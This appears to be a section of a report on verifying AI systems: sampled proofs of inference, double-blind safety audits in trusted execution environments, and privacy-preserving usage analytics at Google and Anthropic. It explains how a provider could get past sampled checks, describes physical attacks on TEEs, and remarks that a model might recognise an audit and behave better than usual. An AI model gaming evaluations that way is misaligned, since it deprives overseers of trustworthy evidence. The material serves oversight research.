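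FlashProve-Next is designed to prove the floating-point calculation itself. While the model answers, the server saves the inputs and outputs of each block of computation, and the provider then commits to them. A hash of the commitment selects random blocks and tokens to check. For each selected block, the provider proves that the saved output matches what the saved input should produce, within a margin for rounding. Because every check starts from the saved input, rounding errors don't build up across layers. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honestly computed blocks and rows fell outside the margin. The design also covers hidden instructions and reasoning, and its commitment to the weights can be reused indefinitely.

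Because FlashProve-Next checks only a sample, it cannot guarantee that a whole answer is right. By default, it guarantees only that less than half of the computation is incorrect and that fewer than half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer, or replace 49% of the tokens, and still pass.

The threshold is high because lower ones need more samples. If half of the blocks are bad, each random check has a 50% chance of missing them, so 105 checks all miss with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that could retry 2⁶⁴ times, hoping for a lucky selection, would have a chance of only about 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws three groups of samples, which makes 315 in all. Song gives the number needed for stricter thresholds:

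| Share of bad computation or tokens that can pass | Samples needed | Cost of proving, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways to save money affect nearly all of an answer. If a provider sends a request to a smaller model, every block is wrong. Mixing two models within one answer requires keeping both in memory and saves less than half of the cost. This argument is persuasive for providers who cheat to save money, but not for tampering. Somebody who changed one account number in a long answer would alter only a few tokens, so FlashProve-Next gives customers no assurance against the attacker Anthropic worries about.

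Some ways of saving money also pass the check. A provider can ignore the parts of a long prompt that barely affect the answer, because the resulting error is no larger than ordinary rounding. In a best-case test on a small model, this saved 34% to 55% of the computation for prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, and 19% to 37% when the check covered one more intermediate value. A provider could also use a more contrived trick and set the model's internal numbers for most of the prompt to zero above an early layer, so that the later layers do trivial but consistent arithmetic. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt in an 80-layer model, but hasn't measured how badly it would damage the answers. Song excludes this trick as too exotic, which is a risky assumption once money depends on passing the check.

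The system is also far from complete. Song has not yet proved that the newest and fastest version is zero-knowledge, and has put off hiding which architecture a model uses. The main demonstration, on Qwen3-0.6B, took 450 seconds of GPU time, with a weaker security target and 153 samples instead of the default 315. A run on a 4-billion-parameter model used a development setting with only a handful of samples. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model proved only one part of the full statement and left the sampled weights public. The first version also doesn't support user-chosen sampling settings, such as temperature, which many commercial APIs offer.

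## Safety benchmarks run inside sealed hardware

FlashProve's proofs hide a model's weights, but producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) needs much less computing to shield secrets from the machine's operator, but people have to trust the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to test a model without showing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer.

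Developers keep model weights secret because the weights are expensive to train and dangerous in the wrong hands. Auditors also keep their test questions secret, so that models cannot be trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data. An auditor who tests a closed model through its API sends the developer every question in plain text. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the auditor cannot verify this.

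Schnabl and colleagues put the model, the questions and the test program into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE runs the benchmark, releases only the overall score and signs a statement of what it ran. Neither the model's owner nor the benchmark's owner should send anything until they know what the TEE will do with it.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check over a network which software a TEE is running. *Double Blind Evals* describes the procedure in detail:

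1. During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware hashes the operating system, for example, and the operating system hashes the audit program.
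3. The TEE creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the new public key and a random number that the verifier has just sent. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It also builds the software from the published source code, hashes the result and compares it with the report.
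6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts its data so that only the TEE it has just checked can read it.

The second step usually works like the hash chain of a log. If the firmware, operating system and audit program have hashes f, s and a, the chip computes r₁ = H(0, f), then r₂ = H(r₁, s), then r₃ = H(r₂, a). If the developer secretly edits the audit program so that it copies the questions to a disk, the hash a changes, and so does r₃. The auditor then sees a mismatch and withholds its questions.

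The comparison in the fifth step works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Ordinary build tools often add details such as the time, which change the hash. A verifier can then tell that the TEE is running some fixed program, but not which one. If the build is reproducible, one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

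Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. If the software allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report. Someone therefore has to read the code to check for openings like this.

### How the result gets tied to the model and the test

In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and the questions. The auditor and the developer then each check the TEE and upload their encrypted files. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so neither side's code can interfere with the signing software. It hashes the model and the audit files, signs a statement linking both hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

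If the developer submitted a specially cautious version of its model, the model hash would differ from that of the version it later deployed. If the auditor dropped the ten hardest questions, the audit hash would differ from the one the regulator had approved. The paper's pseudocode omits the score from the signed data, although the text includes it. A real system has to sign the score too, or someone could attach a better score to a genuine signature.

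The developer cannot read the auditor's program and might worry that it will leak the model's weights. Releasing only one number per audit mostly prevents this. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, which is about 10 bits of information. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits, so copying it through scores would take over three billion audits. A single score could still reveal a small secret, such as whether the model has a particular design.

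The protocol doesn't stop whoever runs the machine from switching it off when a bad score seems likely. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such interference from the attacks they consider. The auditor would notice because they supplied the questions, but someone reading the log would not know that an audit had started.

### The prototype's results and cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of TEEs. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits to fit the available memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

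- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.
- XSum, which asks for short summaries. The researchers scored each summary by its similarity to a reference.
- ToxicChat, a set of messages from chatbot users, some of which try to provoke harmful answers. A classifier counted the toxic replies.

For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and the 16-bit original on a GPU.

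| | TEE, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The TEE should not affect the scores, and these results are consistent with that. With 500 questions, the standard error for MMLU is about 2.2 percentage points, so the three CPU runs differ by little more than chance would produce. The GPU's higher scores on MMLU and XSum come from running the model at full precision and with different limits on text length. The toxicity figures for the TEE and the GPU correspond to 12 and 13 replies out of 500, a negligible difference.

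Inference in the TEE cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as on a GPU ($0.12) and about twice as much as on an ordinary CPU ($2.61). The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. Encryption accounted for very little of the TEE's extra cost over an ordinary CPU, since the TEE was only 10% slower than one with the same number of cores. Most of the extra cost arose because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine and could use only four cores for the model.

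The time an audit takes matters more than its cost. Auditing a million tokens would cost $58, which is small compared with an auditor's salary, but it would take one machine more than six days. The GPU would finish in under an hour and a half.

Developers can also quantize the model inside a TEE and publish an attestation that links the quantized version's hash to the full model's. This shows only that the quantized version came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the quantized version is then a valid approximation for the full model, but the two differed by 7.5 points on MMLU in their tests. An auditor would therefore need separate evidence that they behave alike on the relevant safety questions.

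### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing, which means running protected workloads in TEEs, now works on GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version of their system might have an overhead as low as five times. The hardware itself adds far less, below 5% according to *Double Blind Evals*, which takes the figure from Nvidia instead of measuring it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial across two organisations, which used an Nvidia H100. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and staff from Anthropic ran the trial in 2024. They used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for secret files. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computer needed 71 seconds of that, including the file transfers.

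Google DeepMind then tried this method on a proprietary model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The technical report describes the set-up but doesn't include the model's scores.

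The pilot did not meet the full design. The design lets each side hide some of its code as well as its data, provided the hidden code calls only approved functions, such as adding two matrices, that cannot send data out of the TEE. Gemini relies on too much of Google's private software to meet this condition, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also cannot fully reproduce the builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

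Google therefore supplied the model, some uninspected code, the cloud and part of the attestation. This arrangement is too weak for an evaluator who seriously suspects Google of wanting the questions. But it protects well against prompts leaking into training data by accident, which is probably the more common problem.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced joint research with OpenMined on such evaluations in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

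The largest models are still difficult to run inside sealed hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and an H100 holds 80, so the weights alone need at least 13 chips. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025, confidential computing did not work across several GPUs. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described current versions of it as generally unsuitable for frontier models that take up several terabytes.

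New hardware may remove the memory limit. Nvidia lists its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as in full production. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* calls it the first to offer Nvidia's confidential computing across a whole rack. If each GPU had only as much memory as an H100, the rack's GPUs would still hold 5.8 terabytes in total.

A verifier would then have to check the whole rack instead of one chip. At CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, an Nvidia talk covered the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* also raises the concern that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak details of a model's design. In addition, developers already own many older chips. For now, a small model on one GPU is the only case with much evidence.

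### What the parties must trust

A TEE replaces trust in the machine's operator with trust in the chip maker. If the secrets in a chip leak, or the maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, someone could sign a report for code that never ran. The lowest layers of software are also closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild them. But every customer gets the same layers, which makes it hard for an operator to target one auditor.

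The arrangement is safest when the chip maker and the cloud company are separate, because they would have to collude to cheat. The Nitro prototype lacks this protection, since Amazon both makes the chips and runs the cloud.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If each of three TEEs independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one leaks the weights or questions is about 14%.

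Bugs in the software inside a TEE can also undo its protection. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an audit of a system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The audit found 28 issues, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees.

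Attacks by people with physical access to the hardware are harder to prevent. In 2025, researchers broke current TEEs from Intel and AMD by attaching a device to the connection between processor and memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on those TEEs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice named after the attack, repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason.

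These replies are reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. They are much less reassuring for an audit, because a developer that runs the test in its own data centre has physical access to the machine and the most to gain from a good score. The auditor should insist on a machine outside the developer's buildings, or on an enclosure that reveals tampering.

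Even perfect hardware would guarantee only that the test ran as agreed. A model might recognise the test and behave better than usual, and a low rate of toxic replies is not evidence of whether the model would sabotage its developer's work.

### Linking the audit to the deployed model

An audit is of little use to customers if the provider then serves a different model. *Attestable Audits* extends the protocol to cover this. A new TEE downloads the audit's attestation from the transparency log and includes it in its own attestation. When the provider loads a model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the log. The user checks the TEE, sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer and a signed statement linking the model, prompt, answer and audit score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

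The design uses a fresh TEE for every session, so nothing remains from the previous user. Copying the model into the prototype's TEE took up to two minutes. That delay might be acceptable for a medical or legal decision, but not for a chatbot.

A check on the weights alone would also miss many changes. In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code worse without changing the weights, by adding an instruction to keep its text short. The attestation therefore has to cover the instructions and the serving software too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the built-in instructions. If an auditor tested exactly those versions, customers could confirm that they were using the audited versions. Each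 update would need a new audit, or at least a decision that the old one still applied.

Other companies offer parts of this, mainly to protect customers' privacy. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) notes that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. Miller also describes public logs that preserve attestations, so that auditors can later check what ran on a given day.

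A provider's use of TEEs does not by itself guarantee that prompts stay private. Miller describes an experiment in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only TEE-based services. The leak may have happened outside the TEE, for instance in a reseller's system that handled the prompt before encryption.

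### How ready the technology is

The September 2026 review by Ansari also rates how close each of its twenty mechanisms is to practical use. Four of the ratings bear on sealed audits:

| Mechanism | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in a TEE | Near-term (2 to 3 years) | The hardware exists, but the main model APIs don't offer it |
| A certificate for each answer, naming the input, model and TEE | Requires R&D (5 to 10 years) | Nobody has a production version |
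| Ordinary reports of evaluation results | Currently deployable | Providers already offer them |
| Evaluation results with cryptographic evidence | Requires R&D (5 to 10 years) | No provider offers them |

Schnabl and colleagues built essentially the last of these as a prototype, and their extension for deployed models would provide the certificates in the second row.

The ratings look somewhat pessimistic. Ansari used product documents from May 2026, before Google's pilot, and left out Azure, reasoning that it mostly resells OpenAI's models. But Azure's TEE service is one of the closest existing products to what the first row describes. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

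Ansari also assesses how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. TEE attestation does fairly well against an operator with moderate resources. It can also expose someone who has secretly retrained a model, because changing the weights changes their hash. Filters are less reliable in that case, since retraining can teach a model to get around them.

Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate against an operator with the resources of a state, and the other three, including TEE attestation, as partial protection. Even the partial rating for TEE attestation assumes products that the main providers don't yet sell. A state could run models on its own machines, attack the chips physically or compromise the chip maker's keys.

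Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for international agreements should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside a hostile state's data centre are probably not enough on their own. It suggests adding sensors outside the computers to measure signals such as power consumption. Their readings give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing, but the operator cannot falsify them just by stealing a signing key.

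## Google Recorder: usage statistics from transcripts nobody reads

Anthropic's engineers often could not open the conversations that would have helped them find the faults of 2025. Google has a similar problem with Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises recordings. The developers want to know whether people mostly record meetings, reminders or something else, but the transcripts are private. In October 2025 Google announced a system in which a language model sorts the transcripts by topic inside TEEs. The company receives only approximate totals. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain the design in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*.

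### The path of one transcript

In a talk about the system, Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, uses the example of a voice note. The speaker wants to remember to call an insurance office about a client's claim, and mentions the client's name, policy number and home address. Google should learn only that there was one more reminder, and even that only approximately. The note takes this route:

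1. The phone considers the transcript only if its owner has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone".
2. The phone downloads an encryption key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the transcript. Using attestation, it checks that the key comes from a key service running published code in a TEE. It also checks that a public transparency log contains the service's code and the policy.
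3. The phone encrypts the transcript, attaches the policy so that nobody can swap it for another, and uploads both. Google now stores a file that it cannot read.
4. Later, a program in another TEE asks the key service for the decryption key. The service hands it over only if attestation shows that the policy lists this program.
5. Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters, reads the transcript and assigns it to the topic "reminder". The software then resets the model completely, so one person's transcript cannot influence how the model handles the next.
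6. The programs add up the topics, add random noise to the totals and release only the noisy totals.

This production system runs entirely on CPUs. According to Tandon, it handles batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs, and limits on speed and memory make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google plans to move the work to GPUs with confidential computing.

### The key service and the access policy

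A phone checks the key service, and the key service later checks everything else that handles the phone's transcript. This lets the phone trust programs that haven't started yet. The phone could in principle check every server itself, but it would have to be online when each one runs.

The service enforces an access policy with three layers:

- The top layer lists the kinds of analysis that may use the data, such as counting topics.
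- The middle layer lists the approved versions of each analysis, so that Google can introduce a new version without changing everything at once.
- The bottom layer names the exact programs in one version, the order in which they run, and their privacy settings.

In the sample policy that Cheu and colleagues publish, many machines each decrypt a share of the uploads and compute a partial total without noise. They encrypt the partial totals and send them to another program, which combines them and adds the noise. The policy lets nobody outside the TEEs read the partial totals.

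The key service also records which data the programs have already used, because noise protects people only if an analyst can't keep repeating the same query. A program must update this record before it can get a final result out of the TEEs. The service keeps the record and the decryption keys in the same memory, so if Google wiped the record to rerun an analysis, it would also lose the keys. Several TEEs hold copies of both, so one crash does no harm, but restarting them all would make the stored transcripts permanently unreadable.

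An earlier version of the service, called the ledger, tracked every upload separately. This became a bottleneck, according to *Confidential Federated Compute*, Google Parfait's public code repository for the project. The newer service lets each analysis keep a compact record, such as a note that all data from before a certain date has been used up.

### What the noise guarantees

Totals can reveal information about individuals even when nobody sees the transcripts. If Google knew the exact number of reminders with and without your transcript, subtracting one from the other would reveal whether yours was a reminder. Differential privacy prevents this by making the two totals hard to tell apart.

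Formally, a randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the odds of any result. The term δ, which is zero in the simplest case, allows for a very small probability that this limit fails.

Suppose 10,000 transcripts are reminders, including yours, and one person can change this count by at most 1. The program adds noise z from a Laplace distribution of scale 1, whose density is ½e^(−|z|). A published count of 10,002 means the noise was 2 if your transcript was included and 3 if it wasn't. The densities there are ½e⁻² and ½e⁻³, so this count is e, or about 2.7, times as likely with your transcript as without it. For any other result the two noise values also differ by 1, so the ratio is never above e¹, and the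 method has ε = 1.

The noise barely changes the total. Laplace noise of scale 1 stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time, so for a true count of 10,000, Google would usually see a number between 9,997 and 10,003. The same noise can make counts of rare topics useless, because an error of 3 is as large as a true count of 3. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that your reminder was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result, and someone who started at 1% could reach about 2.7%.

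Repeating a query weakens the guarantee. If an analyst could run the query 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, the typical error would shrink to about 0.14, which is small enough to recover the exact count. The ε values add up, so 100 queries with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 100. A system's privacy budget is the total ε it allows. The published policy for Recorder-style counts lets each upload contribute to at most one result, which is why the key service needs its record of past use.

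### How the deployed method differs

Recorder's developers don't necessarily know all the topics in advance, and the list of topics can itself reveal something about a single user. Tandon's slides include a transcript about an encounter with aliens. If only one person made such a recording, publishing the topic with any count would reveal that the recording exists.

The deployed method therefore also withholds topics whose noisy count is below a threshold. With noise of scale 1 and a threshold of 19, a topic with a single transcript would be published with probability ½e⁻¹⁸, or less than 1 in 100 million. δ allows for this kind of rare failure. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives ε = 1 for a published chart of Recorder topics but doesn't give δ, which a verifier would have to look up in the public configuration.

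The method also has to limit how much one upload can contribute. An upload that counted towards ten topics could change ten totals, and hiding it would require more noise. But too low a limit discards real information, and analysts who can't see the data don't know which limit is sensible. The system therefore estimates a limit from a random part of the uploads and computes the totals from the rest. No upload enters both calculations, so the overall ε doesn't increase.

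Even this estimate needs noise, because an exact one could reveal a single user's data. The system sets the limit near the 83rd percentile, a value that about 83% of uploads don't exceed. Cheu and colleagues imagine an operator who wants to know whether Alice's upload has one topic or two. The operator mixes it with 82 fake uploads that have one topic and 17 that have two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by number of topics, Alice's is the 83rd, so an exact estimate would equal her number.

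Many privacy systems are vulnerable to fake uploads. If a system only promised to combine data from at least 100 people, an operator could add 99 invented people with known data, then subtract their data from the total to recover the real person's. Differential privacy would still protect that person, because its limit on what the output reveals about any one person holds whatever the other records contain.

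### What an outsider can check

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe two ways to check Google's claims without Google's help.

An Android phone can record the key service and policy it accepted, and *Remote attestation verification*, a guide in Google's code repository, explains how verifiers can extract this record from their own phones. The verifier connects the phone to a computer, turns on a debugging option and leaves the phone alone for at least several hours. The test may produce no record, because Google's server decides which phones take part. A successful test covers only what that phone received.

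Outsiders can learn much more by monitoring Rekor, a public transparency log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Phones refuse any key service or policy that is missing from Rekor, so the log contains every version that any phone might accept. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) describes a searchable copy, available since October 2025. The copy is on Google's own BigQuery service, so a suspicious verifier should compare important entries with the original log.

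The verifier can use a log entry to find the policy and read its ε and δ, how many times each upload may be used, and the hashes of the approved programs. They can then build those programs from the published source code and compare hashes. If Google approved a program that released raw transcripts, it would have to publish that program's hash before any phone would send data to the program.

A bad policy would be visible in the log, but the log doesn't block it, so someone still has to check. The code that a verifier has to read or trust includes a Linux kernel. Google itself signs the approvals. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, but the production system did not use this option when they updated their paper in March 2025. The repository's instructions still describe a full, checkable link from source code to program as a goal,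 so a verifier should try rebuilding the program before relying on that link.

The phone is harder to check than the server. Google publishes the code that verifies the key service and encrypts the data, but the apps that run this code may be proprietary. The log is therefore not evidence that an app sends transcripts only through this system.

### One upload or one person

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as "user-level", and Tandon repeats this, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system currently treats each upload as a separate unit. The design supports only the per-upload guarantee, because the policy fixes ε for each upload and does not prevent one person from sending several.

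If someone's phone sent seven reminders that all entered the same total, that person could change the count by 7. With noise of scale 1, their presence could change the odds of a result by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, instead of about 2.7 for a single reminder.

User-level protection would hold for a single set of totals if each person had one phone and it uploaded only once. The phone's software can enforce such a schedule, for example by blocking a second upload within 24 hours. Recorder may well do this, in which case Google's description would be right for that set of totals. But Cheu and colleagues leave the schedule to the team that runs the analysis, so a verifier who reads only the access policy can't confirm it. Even if each phone uploads only once per set, a person who contributes to weekly totals for a year could reach a combined ε of 52.

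Google planned to fix the mismatch by putting a consistent identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload. Programs in the TEE could then group a person's uploads from a period such as a week and limit their combined influence before adding noise.

### Side channels and deletion

The guarantee also depends on information leaving the TEE only through the totals. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes, or the pattern in which it reads memory. Google can see a file's length without decrypting it, and a long file probably contains a long recording. Physical attacks on the chips are also out of scope, although Google presumably has physical access to the servers.

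Gascón and Raykova wrote in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026) that researchers will probably find new side channels in TEEs. They presented a Google system that adds a layer of cryptography, so that a broken TEE would still not expose anyone's data. Phones encrypt their numbers so that servers can add them up without decrypting them, and only the noisy sum ever becomes readable. This is a clear improvement for simple counts, and Google is using it to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work. It doesn't solve Recorder's problem, because Gemma has to read a whole transcript to classify it.

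Outsiders also cannot verify when Google deletes the data. Each encryption key has an expiry date, after which the key service erases it and the transcripts become unreadable. But the service takes the time from a clock that Google controls. Google has a good reason to keep that clock accurate. If it ran far behind, new keys would already be out of date and phones would stop uploading. Uploads would also stop if it ran far ahead, and Google would lose existing data early. However, Google could freeze the clock after collecting a batch, which would keep the old keys from expiring for as long as it was willing to go without new data. Even then, only the approved programs could use those keys.

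### Private totals with unverified labels

Google can change Gemma's prompt without changing the policy. The program loads the prompt and the model's weights from outside the TEE when it starts, and the policy doesn't cover them. Cheu and colleagues left them out deliberately, because the noise protects each upload whatever the prompt is. If the prompt were "Does this transcript mention Michael Turner?", the noise would hide whether the count was 0 or 1.

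This flexibility lets developers try a new question without waiting for a new policy. But it also means that people who agree to share transcripts can't find out from the log what Google asks about them. A developer could switch from "What is the topic?" to "Does the speaker sound ill?", and some users might object to the second question even though the totals would be just as private mathematically.

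A verifier also can't tell whether the labels are right. If Gemma classified every shopping list as a business meeting, every attestation and hash would still be correct. Google could also distort the totals by adding fake uploads, though it would have little reason to mislead itself. Cheu and colleagues show a chart of topics but don't report how often Gemma's labels match a person's judgement. The chart is therefore much better evidence of how Google handles transcripts than of what people record.

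### Clio: summaries without a formal limit

A list of topics can't reveal a use that nobody thought to include. Anthropic built Clio to find such uses in conversations with Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Analysts see only the descriptions and sizes of the clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

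Clio, Recorder's system and Google's Urania, which also summarises conversations, make different compromises:

| | Recorder | Clio | Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| What analysts see | Totals for each topic | Written descriptions of clusters | Descriptions written from common keywords |
| Mathematical limit on what results reveal | Yes, for each upload | No | Yes, for each conversation |
| Outsiders can check which code ran | Yes, if the TEE is secure | No | No |

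Clio relies on four safeguards. The model leaves private details out of each summary, and the system drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. The model is told again to omit private details when it describes a cluster, and another check removes any description that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters from a test on 5,000 conversations. They thought a formal privacy guarantee would be difficult because Clio produces rich text instead of a few numbers.

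Without a formal guarantee, confidence in a system depends on how hard people have tried to break it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of synthetic chats in a local copy of Clio, though from far fewer when the copy processed more chats. Kairouz also worked on Urania and the Recorder system, so he has an interest in how Clio compares with them, but the result is still a reason to be wary of safeguards that depend on a model following instructions.

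Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was working on better filters and tighter access. It has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups run studies with it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers an attack like the one on the local copy possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which conversations a study will sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might know this. The audit is good evidence that casual snooping would fail,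 but it didn't settle this disagreement.

Drawing on the pilot, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) also explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. In a hypothetical example in the appendix, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running. It might label someone who wants book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "not applicable".

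The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, whose conversations anyone can read. This caught some mistakes, but other questions worked there and then failed on Claude traffic, where casual and creative use is less common. Google could test Recorder's prompts on public recordings in the same way, but would face the same problem if those recordings differed from what people record on their phones.

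### Urania: a formal limit and its price

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to produce summaries like Clio's with differential privacy. It adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and again when it measures cluster sizes, and it drops clusters that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords.

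Another model writes the description from those keywords alone. It has no access to the conversations, so it can't leak one even if it follows instructions badly. This works because further processing of a differentially private result can't weaken the privacy protection. A rare illness mentioned in a single conversation would appear in the description only if it was on the keyword list and the noise happened to push it above more common words.

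Liu and colleagues measured the resulting loss by comparing Urania with a simplified version of Clio on public chatbot conversations. The table shows the share of the simplified version's topics that Urania also found. The total ε is the sum of the amounts for clustering, cluster sizes, choosing the keyword list and counting keywords.

| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
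| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest protection to 300 at the strongest. Much of the loss came from the clustering step, which placed some centres so far from any conversation that their clusters were empty. An ε of 5 is not very strict, since it lets one conversation change the odds of a result by a factor of almost 150, but Urania still lost most of the detail in this dataset at that setting.

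Language models used as judges chose Urania's summaries over the simplified version's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But they compared summaries of individual conversations, so the results don't account for topics that Urania missed. When a model scored the two kinds of summary separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, also report an attack meant to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. Its AUC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The attack was weak against both, so the difference is poor evidence that Urania is safer in practice, and the mathematical guarantee is a much better reason to think so.

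Larger datasets make the compromise easier, because noise of the same size matters less when clusters contain more conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. The study analysed roughly 800 clusters, including one about making people in photos bald, and published a selection of the titles and overall statistics. The total ε was at most 0.04, with a δ of zero, so one conversation could change the odds of any result by at most about 4%. Random sampling helped, because any given conversation was unlikely to be in the study.

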